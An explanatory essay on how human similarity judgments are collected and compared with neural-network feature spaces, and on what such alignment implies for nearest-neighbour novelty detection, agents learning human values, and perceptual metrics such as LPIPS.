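# Human similarity judgments, learned feature spaces and machine judgments of novelty

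## Similarity judgments, feature spaces and novelty scores

People can tell at a glance that a cat resembles a dog more than it resembles a candelabra. Psychologists have collected such judgments since the 1950s and use them to infer how people's minds arrange what they know. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition, also arrange things, by turning each image or text into a list of numbers, with some lists closer together than others. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning compare the human and network arrangements, and some retrain networks to make their arrangement more like the human one.

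The comparison also bears on judgments of strangeness. A program can detect unusual items by measuring how far their lists of numbers lie from those of familiar items, so its results depend on the network's distances. Even if those distances match our sense of similarity, the program may not flag the same items we find strange, and this needs checking. Agreement about how similar two items are may not carry over to strangeness, which depends on how an item compares with everything that counts as normal.

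Part of the interest in this question comes from AI safety. In the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make some. The simplest concept that fits the examples may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce and useless. The narrowest concept covers only the 10,000 originals, none of which the system can copy exactly. Taylor and colleagues want a "conservative" concept in between, one that leads to a pretty average screwdriver. An ordinary classifier does not supply it, because a search for the object with the highest score tends to turn up edge cases that were never among the negative examples. They suggest that good anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of unusual items, might help,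 though they are unsure whether conservative concepts form a natural kind at all. According to a page on the *conservative concept* at LessWrong, an online forum, keeping to normal instances would bring a powerful system closer to safety without making it safe. Even this much requires the detector to flag the same things that people find unusual, and a detector whose features barely register size would accept the tiny screwdriver.

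### Feature vectors and cosine similarity

An image network passes the pixels through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The numbers at one chosen layer, often hundreds or thousands of them, form the image's feature vector, and the feature space contains all these vectors. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared a wide range of networks with human judgments in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* and found that the last layers matched those judgments better than earlier layers did.

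To compare two vectors x and y, researchers often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths. Suppose a network had only three features and gave a cat the vector (4, 3, 0), a dog (3, 4, 0) and a candelabra (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The products for cat and dog add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 9/25 = 0.36 for cat and candelabra, and 12/25 = 0.48 for dog and candelabra. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

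Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, unlike Euclidean (straight-line) distance and the dot product x · y. If every number in the dog's vector doubles, its cosine with the cat stays at 0.96, but the Euclidean distance between the two grows from 1.4 to 5.4, almost as far as from cat to candelabra (5.7). A network therefore has no single built-in measure of similarity. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues chose the cosine over the dot product because it nearly always matched human judgments as well or better. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses the dot product.

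### How researchers collect human judgments

The most direct method is to show people two items at a time and ask them to rate the similarity on a scale. The number of ratings grows quickly, however, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) point out in *Inverse MDS* that 10 items need 45 ratings while 100 items need 4,950. Over a session that long, a person's idea of what counts as "a 6" may also drift, since they can no longer see their earlier ratings.

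Kriegeskorte and Mur proposed a faster method, in which people drag pictures around a screen so that similar ones end up close together. Each placement sets an item's distance to all the others at once. But a screen has two dimensions, and a person's sense of similarity may have many more. It is also hard to place very similar items precisely. Among a hundred assorted objects, the faces would sit in a tight clump, where small mouse errors would obscure the real differences between them. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore ask for several arrangements. After the first, an algorithm selects subsets for which the evidence is still weak, such as the faces, and people spread these over the whole screen. The method then combines all the arrangements into one table of dissimilarities.

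In other tasks, people only make a choice. In the two-alternative task, a person sees a reference item and two candidates, and says which candidate is closer to the reference. Participants in *Core dimensions of human material perception* did this with photographs of materials. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, is based on judgments from the same kind of task, with a photograph as the reference and two distorted copies of it as the candidates. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. Neither task requires people to interpret a scale in the same way or to say how similar two things are.

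Collecting choices also has a drawback, because the number of possible triplets grows rapidly with the number of items. The 1,854 objects of THINGS, a widely used collection of object photographs, yield 1.06 billion. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, gathered 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people online and fitted a model to them that estimates the rest. With choice data, the similarity of two items is the probability that people put them together, averaged over many third items. The averaging matters because a single third item can sway the answer. In the study of materials, participants treated chrome and moonstone as similar when the other option was paper, and as dissimilar when it was tin.

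To apply the odd-one-out task to a network, the experimenter computes the cosine for each of the three pairs, finds the pair with the highest value, and counts the remaining item as the network's answer. With the invented vectors above, cat and dog are the closest pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its answer matches the human one, and guessing would give an accuracy of one third.

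All of this treats similarity as a distance, an assumption that has many critics. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) summarizes the debate. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected in 1972 that things can be alike in indefinitely many ways, so no single definition of similarity exists. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out that some similarity judgments change with the direction of the comparison, while distance is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances predict human judgments very well if the dimensions of the space are weighted differently in different contexts. Most work on networks uses distance, as Nosofsky did, but omits his changing weights for convenience.

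### Disagreement between people and the noise ceiling

Almost everyone picks the same odd one out from cat, dog and candelabra. People disagree more about knife, table and candelabra, another example from Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, because the knife and candelabra are long and thin, while the table and candelabra might both stand in a dining room. Suppose 17 of 25 people pick the table. A model gives one answer per triplet, so it can match at most 17 of the 25, or 68%. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could be expected to reach, given how much people disagree.

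For the THINGS triplets this ceiling is low. In an early batch of the data, 25 people answered each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets, and their answers put the highest achievable accuracy at 67.22%, give or take about a percentage point. A network with 50% accuracy is therefore a good deal better than it looks, since it is roughly halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading name for what sets the limit. Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, and estimated the ceiling for predicting one person's choices at 86.34%, against about 68% between people. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so memory may have raised the higher figure. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between individuals rather than carelessness, which would have lowered both figures. A model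 fitted to the pooled answers learns the group's overall sense of similarity, which need not match that of any one member.

### Representational alignment and how RSA measures it

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey, defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. It divides any study of alignment into five components. Two are the systems, such as a network and a group of people, and the data, such as a set of photographs. The measurements in this example are the activations of one network layer and people's answers to some task. An optional embedding step makes the raw measurements comparable, for instance by converting millions of odd-one-out choices into coordinates for each object. The alignment function then reduces the comparison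 to a single number. Some researchers only want that number, while others want to map two systems into a shared space or change one system to raise the number.

The individual features of a network have no counterparts in a table of human ratings, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relations between items instead. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. For each system, the researcher fills in a square table with the dissimilarity of every pair of items. The table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so only one half carries information. The researcher then correlates that half of the network's table with the same half of the human one, usually by rank, because researchers seldom have reason to expect that a distance twice as large in the network means a rating twice as large from people.

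With the three invented vectors, and equally invented human ratings, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair | Network (1 − cosine) | Rank | People (dissimilarity from 1 to 10) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.04 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog, candelabra | 0.52 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| cat, candelabra | 0.64 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Here it is 0.5, because both systems rank cat and dog as the closest pair but differ on which animal is less like a candelabra. Real studies have many more pairs (118 photographs give 6,903), and their methods vary in the details. For example, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) measures the dissimilarity between two vectors as one minus their Pearson correlation, then compares the tables of dissimilarities with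 Spearman's coefficient.

RSA also has a noise ceiling, for which Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they convert each participant's table to ranks, average the tables, and take the mean correlation between this average and the individual tables. No other table can have a higher mean correlation with them. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's table with the average of the others. If a model falls below this range, a better model is possible. If it reaches the range but the ceiling is far below 1, better data are needed before looking for a better model.

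RSA scores need careful interpretation. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe two systems that carry the same two signals, A and B. The first devotes 99% of its units to A and 1% to B, and the second does the reverse. A regression that predicts one system from the other would rate them identical, while RSA would rate them very dissimilar. Both results are informative, because the systems carry the same signals in very different proportions. The choice of items can also make a score misleading. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture may look well aligned with people who rely on shape until both are tested on pictures in which shape and texture conflict. In their survey, the researchers also warn that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs, which include novelty scores.

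### Novelty scores, reference sets and AUROC

A novelty score says how far an item lies from a reference set, the examples that count as normal. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes about the simplest version. Take a network that someone has already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and leave it unchanged. Run every normal image through it and store the feature vectors. For a new image y, compute its vector f(y), find the k stored vectors nearest to it, and average the distances:

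score(y) = (1/k) × Σ ‖f(y) − f(x)‖, where x runs over the k nearest reference images

If the score exceeds a threshold, y counts as an anomaly. The number k is usually small. *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) sets it to 5 and squares the distances, which gives farther neighbours more weight. Suppose the reference set is the earlier cat and dog, and k is 2. A wolf at (4, 4, 0) is 1 away from each, so it scores 1. The candelabra is 5.7 from the cat and 5.1 from the dog, so it scores 5.4.

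A still simpler score is the distance to the average of the whole reference set. It works slightly less well. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, *PANDA* (2020) reports 94.2% for distance to the average and 96.2% for nearest neighbours. One likely reason is that normal things come in clusters. If the reference set contains cats and candelabras, its average falls at a point where there are neither, but an object at that point would count as perfectly normal under the simpler score.

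Those percentages are values of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal item. Suppose two anomalies score 5 and 2, and three normal items score 1, 1.5 and 3. The anomaly has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 2 against 3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and one that scores every anomaly above every normal item gets 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be calculated without a threshold but can't be used to choose one.

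Testing an anomaly detector requires labels, and these seldom come from people's judgments of strangeness. In the usual test on CIFAR10, one category is treated as normal and images from the other nine as anomalies. If horses are the normal category, an ordinary photograph of a truck counts as an anomaly, but a horse in a bizarre pose does not. A detector can score 96% on such a test and still rank the horses from ordinary to odd in an order that no person would recognise.

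## What agreement on similarity implies for agreement on novelty

A novelty score depends on the network's features, the distance between them, the reference set, and the rule that combines the distances into one number. Aligning a network with people changes only the features and the distance. For example, the method in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* fits a linear transform of the features to the odd-one-out choices from THINGS, while preserving the network's local similarities. It does not specify what counts as normal, or whether a detector should average five distances or take the smallest.

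People may not judge novelty by a detector's rule. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned categories from a machine teacher. When each category formed a column, participants often did not copy the label of the nearest example, and several seemed to be filling in a tiling pattern instead. These participants were assigning categories, but people judging novelty could easily depart from a detector's rule in a similar way.

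### When small errors in distance keep the order

Suppose a person and a machine both score the novelty of a new item y by its average distance to the k nearest items in the same reference set. If the human distance h(y, r) and the machine distance m(y, r) differ by at most e for every reference item r, then the two novelty scores also differ by at most e.

To see why, take the k reference items nearest to y by the person's distances. Their average human distance is the human score, H(y). The machine's distance to each of these items exceeds the person's by at most e, so their average machine distance is at most H(y) + e. The machine's own k nearest items may be different, but their average machine distance can't be larger, so the machine's score, M(y), is also at most H(y) + e. The same argument with person and machine exchanged gives H(y) ≤ M(y) + e.

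Now take another new item x that people find less novel, with H(y) − H(x) > 2e. Then

M(y) ≥ H(y) − e > H(x) + e ≥ M(x)

and the machine also ranks y above x. If e is 0.2, items with human scores of 2.0 and 1.5 keep their order, while items with scores of 1.7 and 1.5 may swap. The neighbours themselves need not match. A detector can measure an odd horse against different horses from the ones a person has in mind and still get its oddness about right.

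Human distances have no natural unit, so the comparison only makes sense after multiplying all machine distances by a suitable constant, which does not affect the machine's ranking. The bound applies only to plain distances. If a detector squares them, an error of 0.2 changes a neighbour's term by at most 0.44 at distance 1 but by up to 2.04 at distance 5, so the guarantee is weakest for the most remote items.

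*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a related probabilistic argument about the neighbours rather than the scores. An item can cross the boundary between the k nearest neighbours and the rest only if the error in its distance exceeds its gap to that boundary. The chance of such an error therefore limits the chance that two networks disagree about whether the item is a neighbour.

### Why an average says little about rare items

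The bound holds only if e covers every relevant pair, and alignment studies seldom report such an e. RSA and odd-one-out accuracy are averages over a whole set of items, so one unusual item barely affects them. In a set of 1,000 items, each item appears in only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, so a network could badly misplace one item with almost no loss in its RSA score.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for comparisons of the form "is A closer to B than to C?". If two spaces agree on all such comparisons, and someone then moves 20 of 1,000 items to arbitrary places in one of them, agreement cannot fall below about 94%. Soares and colleagues present this as a virtue, and it is one if the 20 items are corrupted files, but in novelty detection those items may be the anomalies. The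 usual alignment data also come from photographs of everyday things, so the average agreement may not include any strange items.

Averages also hide errors among close pairs. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) modified RSA so that close pairs count more than distant ones. In a toy example, they placed 20 points in five groups, then shuffled the points within each group while keeping the group centres fixed. Ordinary RSA between the two arrangements was 0.93, but the version restricted to each point's nearest neighbour gave −0.16. They also compared 16 language models. Agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods they tested, which covered 0.5% of the sentences.

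Some of that drop may occur because close pairs differ little in distance, so an error of a given size changes their order more easily. The drop affects novelty scores whatever its cause, because they depend on the shortest distances from the new item. Agreement at long range helps to detect obvious anomalies, such as a truck among horses, but ranking the horses by novelty depends on much smaller distances.

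Even agreement on which items are neighbours would not be enough for agreement on novelty, because a novelty score also needs the distances, and these seem to be harder to share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines the idea that networks converge on a common representation as they improve. After correcting for chance agreement, it finds that they converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the local distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise finds that agreement weakens sharply once the shared neighbours must also have nearly equal distances or cosines. Both papers compare networks with each other, so they don't measure the gap between networks and people.

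### A counterexample with four items

A detector can pass the odd-one-out test and still fail on novelty. Suppose there are two normal items, r1 and r2, and two new ones, x and y. The machine's distances equal the human distances for every pair except x and r1.

| Pair | Human distance | Machine distance |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 1 | 1 |
| x, r1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| y, r1 | 2 | 2 |
| y, r2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
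| x, r2 | 3 | 3 |
| r1, r2 | 4 | 4 |

Four items form four triplets. The person and the machine both pick r1 as the odd one out from x, y and r1, and r2 from x, y and r2, because x and y are the closest pair in each triplet. From x, r1 and r2, both pick r2, because x and r1 are the closest pair, at a distance of 1.5 for the person and 2.2 for the machine. Both also pick r2 from y, r1 and r2. The machine's odd-one-out accuracy is therefore 100%, and its rank correlation with the human distances is 0.94.

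Each new item's novelty score is its distance to the nearest normal item. Using the person's distances, x scores 1.5 and y scores 2, so y is more novel. The machine's distances give x a score of 2.2 and y a score of 2, so x is more novel. The error bound allows this reversal because e is 0.7 and the human scores differ by only 0.5, which is less than 2e = 1.4. The ranking also depends on how the distances are combined. If each score is instead the average distance to both normal items, x and y tie at 2.25 for the person, while the machine scores x at 2.6 and y at 2.25.

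The odd-one-out task doesn't expose the error because it reveals only the closest pair in each triplet. A two-alternative question, "is x or y closer to r1?", would have exposed it. But such questions always compare two distances from the same item, so they can miss other changes. Soares and colleagues place four points on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, with D very large, then move the last one to D + 1. The order of the other points by distance from each point stays the same, so the answers to two-alternative questions don't change. Suppose the points at 0 and D are normal and the other two are new. The new items' novelty scores are 1 and 2 before the move and 1 and 1 after it. Moving the last point further, to D + 0.5, would reverse their original order.

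To rule this out, an experimenter would have to compare pairs that share no item, and ask whether x is closer to r1 than y is to r2. If person and machine agree on all comparisons between pairs, they agree on the ranking by single nearest neighbour. They can still disagree on the ranking by average distance to several neighbours. Suppose x lies 1 and 5 from the two normal items and y lies 2 and 3 from them, which gives averages of 3 and 2.5. If the machine shortens only the 5, to 3.5, the distances keep their order, but the average for x falls to 2.25, below that for y.

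### A lifetime of experience as the reference set

So far the person and the machine have shared a reference set. Suppose instead that the machine reproduces all the human distances exactly, but its reference set contains only r2. It then scores x at 3 and y at 2.5. The person, who also knows r1, still scores them at 1.5 and 2, so the two rank x and y in opposite orders even though they agree on every distance.

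People judge novelty against a lifetime of experience, while a detector uses a stored reference set. Adding items to that set can lower a nearest-neighbour score but never raise it. A detector with only 500 stored photographs of horses will therefore give a zebra a high score, though most people have seen zebras in books and find nothing odd about them. Conversely, a detector whose reference set consists of deep-sea fish will accept creatures that would startle an aquarium visitor. Even a large pretraining dataset does not close this gap by itself. It shapes the features, but the usual nearest-neighbour detector measures distance only to the stored normal images.

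*Witnessed k-Distance* (2011) describes a stability result for a close relative of the k-nearest-neighbour score, the root mean squared distance to the k nearest neighbours. If the reference set changes, this score changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the old reference items must move to match the new ones. The constant is one divided by the square root of the share of the reference set that the k neighbours make up. With k = 5 and 1,000 reference images, that share is 0.005 and the constant is about 14. The bound is small when someone replaces a few photographs with similar ones, but it guarantees very little about how scores would differ between a folder of images and everything a person has seen in a lifetime.

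Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, run into this difficulty when they ask which images are "out of distribution" for people. Machine learning defines that term by distance from the training data, but people have no finite training set. Xu and colleagues instead define it by difficulty, measured as how far a distortion, such as blur or low contrast, lowers people's recognition accuracy compared with clear images. Of 65 distortion conditions, 58 changed accuracy significantly, and the most extreme ones left people guessing. This puts different distortions on one human scale, but the scale doesn't measure strangeness. A badly blurred photograph of an ordinary dog would count as further out of distribution than a clear photograph of a dog with six legs, which is much stranger but easy to recognise.

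An experimenter can narrow the gap by first showing people the detector's normal images, then asking which new images look unusual among them. People and the detector then have nominally the same reference set, but people cannot forget everything else they have seen, and seeing the normal images first may change what they find similar.

### Alignment and learning from few examples

To judge whether something is new, a system must compare it with things it already knows. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, analysed how alignment affects this step. Few-shot learning is learning a new category from a handful of examples. They define alignment as the share of questions "is A closer to B than to C?" on which two systems agree, and ε as the share on which the systems disagree.

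They then imagine a game. Alice sees a new object that Bob can't see, and answers such questions about where it lies among objects they both know. If their representations agree perfectly, Bob needs a number of answers that grows at least as fast as d log n, where n is the number of known objects and d the number of dimensions. If they disagree on a share ε, each answer has a probability ε of being wrong in Bob's space. Engineers call this a noisy channel, and information theory gives the useful information in each answer, in bits:

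C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Bob now needs at least 1/C times as many answers. With ε = 0.1, C is 0.53 and he needs about 1.9 times as many. With ε = 0.25 he needs 5.3 times as many, and at ε = 0.5 he learns nothing from the answers. Above 0.5 he needs fewer answers again, because if he knows that 90% of Alice's answers are wrong for him, he can reverse them all. The predicted relationship is therefore U-shaped, with few-shot learning best at high and very low alignment and worst in between.

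Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image networks, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They trained a simple classifier on each network's features to recognize the 100 categories of small photographs in CIFAR100, using 1 to 80 examples per category. The most aligned networks did best, followed by the least aligned, and those in the middle did worst. Alignment could account for about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that most networks misclassify, the five networks with the highest triplet agreement classified 45% correctly, against 18% for the five nearest the average and 30% for the five lowest. After a correction for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations with performance on this and two other difficult image sets were significant but small, from 0.15 to 0.24 for the network's first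 guess.

The U is real in these data, but I am less convinced by its explanation. The theory puts the bottom of the curve at 50% agreement, whereas the correlational test measures each network's distance from the average network. Soares and colleagues also suspect that geometry makes agreement far below 50% very rare, which would leave few real networks on that side of the U. The least aligned networks may learn well for reasons unrelated to their alignment with people.

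The account also includes a theorem that seems to contradict the point about rare items. It states that a more aligned network disagrees less with people, on average, even on the object where they disagree most. But the proof assumes that disagreements are independent across comparisons. With 100 objects and 3% disagreement overall, independence would keep the disagreement rate under 4% even for the worst object. Yet each object appears in 3% of the comparisons, so the same overall rate could come from a single object on which the network and people disagree almost every time. Real networks probably lie somewhere in between, and disagreements are likely to be concentrated on anomalies, because these are unlike anything in the training data. The experiments also hint at this. The link between alignment and few-shot learning was weaker on images of clothing and weaker still on handwritten digits,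 which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment.

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* includes a version of the Alice and Bob game with real students, who generally learned more from a machine teacher whose representation resembled theirs. A teacher with an alignment of 0.8 that got 40% of its labels wrong produced about the same results as an error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3.

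### Alignment and unsafe choices

Misplacing a new item can have worse consequences than a poor grade. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, consider a robot assistant that learns from its owner's reactions. If it is penalized for stealing candy, it should also avoid worse thefts without trying them first. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar.

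In simulations by Wynn and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chose from a set of actions with invented morality scores between −3 and 3, and used a fixed table of similarities to extend what it learned from one action to others. They made the table less accurate to varying degrees by computing some of the similarities from random scores. Over more than 2,300 runs, agents with more accurate tables took fewer immoral actions, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.80 depending on the learning algorithm. Agents with very inaccurate tables did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity. The result is partly built in, because the correct table came from the morality scores the agent was trying to learn, so making it less accurate also removed information about those scores.

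A test with human data avoids this problem. Wynn and colleagues collected similarity ratings for 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and separate ratings of how moral each action was. They also took similarity tables from 20 language models. The correlations between these tables and the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Agents using the models' tables learned on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. In this second phase, agents with more human-like tables again chose fewer immoral actions (correlation −0.69).

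The correlation was stronger, at −0.77, for alignment on the similarities between new and known actions alone, and only −0.49 for alignment on the similarities among the known actions. This is because the new-to-known similarities have more effect on the prediction. Suppose an agent knows two actions with a score of 1 each, and all similarities are 0.5. The learning rule that Wynn and colleagues analyse then predicts 0.67 for a new action. Raising its similarity to the known actions by 0.1 shifts the prediction by 0.13, while raising the similarity between the known actions by 0.1 shifts it by only 0.04. A nearest-neighbour novelty score uses only the distances from the new item to the reference items. An alignment study for novelty detection should therefore report agreement on new-to-known pairs separately.

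The results were more mixed during the learning phase. For morality, compassion and loyalty, agents with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions, meaning actions that humans rated below 50 out of 100. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these were just under the cutoff, and that the same agents took far fewer severely bad actions. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that an agent's apparent safety depends on the choice of cutoff.

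Wynn and colleagues also gave agents a table based only on the length of each description. An agent with this table took 594 immoral actions in 1,000 rounds of learning, compared with 38 for an agent with the human table. When the reward was the length of the description, agents with the length table did better in the learning phase. Human similarity helps an agent learn what people care about but gives no general advantage on other tasks. When Wynn and colleagues let chatbots choose the actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral action per run, so the task was too easy to show much about how the chatbots' representations affect safety.

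Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained the internal representations of language models to arrange moral concepts as people do, with typical cases of harm or betrayal near the centre of each category. This made the models harder to trick with unfamiliar wording into giving harmful answers. Training the models' answers to match the same human judgments taught them to give the right verdicts, but it barely changed the internal arrangement and made the models easier to trick.

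## Laboratory judgments of altered images: LPIPS and later metrics

The simplest way to test whether a network's distances match people's judgments is to compare a single image with altered copies of it. Engineers who compress, sharpen or colour photographs need to know how different the result looks from the original, and they can't ask people every time. Instead they use a perceptual metric, which computes a distance between two images that should match how different they look. Several of these metrics use the same network features as novelty detectors, and researchers have compared them with hundreds of thousands of human judgments.

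### Why pixel distance and SSIM fail

Comparing two images pixel by pixel, the obvious method, can give the same distance for a change that removes detail and one that preserves it. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which makes fine, faint stripes. Blurring the row to a flat 0.5 changes every pixel by 0.1 and wipes out the stripes. Brightening the row by 0.1 changes every pixel by the same amount but leaves the stripes intact.

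SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches by their average brightness, their contrast and their pattern of light and dark. For patches x and y with means μx and μy, variances σx² and σy², and covariance σxy,

SSIM(x, y) = (2μxμy + c₁)(2σxy + c₂) / ((μx² + μy² + c₁)(σx² + σy² + c₂))

The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable, and on this brightness scale they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical patches score 1. For the stripes, the two measures give these results:

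| Altered copy | Pixel values | Mean squared pixel difference | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Blurred | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.91 |

SSIM handles the blurred stripes well, but it penalizes blur much less in photographs, where most of the variation within a patch comes from coarse shading and large edges. If fine detail makes up 5% of the variance and blur removes all of it, SSIM falls only to 2 × 0.95 / 1.95, or 0.97. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) compared SSIM with distances in a neural network's features. Image pairs that were close by SSIM but far apart in the network's features generally contained blur.

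The shifted stripes look just like the original, yet their SSIM is close to the lowest possible value. SSIM was not designed for images that have been shifted or warped, though people often use it on them.

### How LPIPS computes a distance

Zhang and colleagues called their alternative LPIPS, for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares two images by their activations in a network that someone has already trained, usually to classify photographs. Each layer of such a network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number belongs to one channel, a learned filter that the network applies all over the image. The calculation has six steps:

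1. Run both images through the network and keep the activations of several layers.
2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over all positions in the layer.
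6. Add up the averages of the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − zₗₚ)‖²

where l runs over the layers and p over the Nₗ positions in layer l. The normalised lists for the two images are yₗₚ and zₗₚ, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

For example, a layer might have two positions and two channels, with channel weights of 1 and 0.5. At the first position, the original has activations (3, 4) and the copy has (4, 3). Dividing each vector by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, which become −0.2 and 0.1 after weighting, and their squares add up to 0.05. At the second position, the original has (0, 5) and the copy has (0, 10). Both become (0, 1), so this position adds nothing. The average over the two positions is 0.025. If a second layer contributes 0.2, the LPIPS distance is 0.225.

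If all weights were 1, each position would contribute twice its cosine distance (one minus the cosine). At the first position, that is 2 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.08. LPIPS therefore resembles the cosine comparison of whole feature vectors, except that it compares the two images only at matching positions, such as the top left corner of each.

In the standard version of LPIPS, only the weights are learned from human choices. Zhang and colleagues fitted one weight per channel and left the network unchanged. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, that meant 1,152 weights. They did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should not make two images count as more similar. About half the weights ended up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% of those in the fifth.

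### The BAPPS judgments

Zhang and colleagues collected the human choices in the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset, or BAPPS. In the main test, people saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and chose which of two altered copies looked more like it. They made some 484,000 choices, taking about three seconds for each. Some copies had ordinary defects such as noise, blur, colour shifts or compression artifacts, and others had defects introduced by small neural networks. A separate test set used the output of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colour images or fill in missing video frames.

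The patches are small so that people judge texture, colour and sharpness rather than what the picture is about. A patch of that size seldom shows a whole object. Participants can still decide for themselves whether colour matters more than sharpness, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, of just-noticeable differences, as a check. People saw a patch for one second and then, after a quarter of a second, another patch, and said whether the two were the same. This question has a correct answer, and a good metric should assign short distances to the pairs that people confuse. Across the metrics and networks, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.93.

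A metric earns credit on the first test according to the share of people who agree with it. These are the averages over all six test sets:

| Method | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| SSIM | 63.1 |
| Pixel distance | 63.2 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 64.3 |
| BiGAN, a network trained without labels | 68.4 |
| VGG, a classifier | 67.0 |
| AlexNet, a classifier | 68.9 |
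| LPIPS (AlexNet with fitted weights) | 69.8 |
| One person predicting another | 73.9 |

The noise ceiling is higher than the figure for people. When four of five people pick the left copy, one person predicts another correctly with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, while a metric that always sides with the majority scores 80%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) lists the majority scores for each test set, which average about 80%. That average is probably a little high, because each example has only five votes. Measured from guessing to this ceiling, SSIM gets a little under halfway and LPIPS about two thirds of the way.

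Most of the improvement over SSIM came from training the network on some other visual task. The random network was barely better than pixel distance, while networks that had learned to classify photographs, solve jigsaw puzzles or generate images all did well. Fitting weights to human choices added only about one point for AlexNet.

When Zhang and colleagues fitted all of AlexNet's weights to those choices, instead of the channel weights alone, agreement on the artificial distortions rose from 78.7% to 80.6%. On the output of real programs, it fell from 65.3% to 64.3%, below the 65.0% of the unmodified network. Both tests used the same question and patch size, so a modest change in the type of defect was enough to cancel the benefit.

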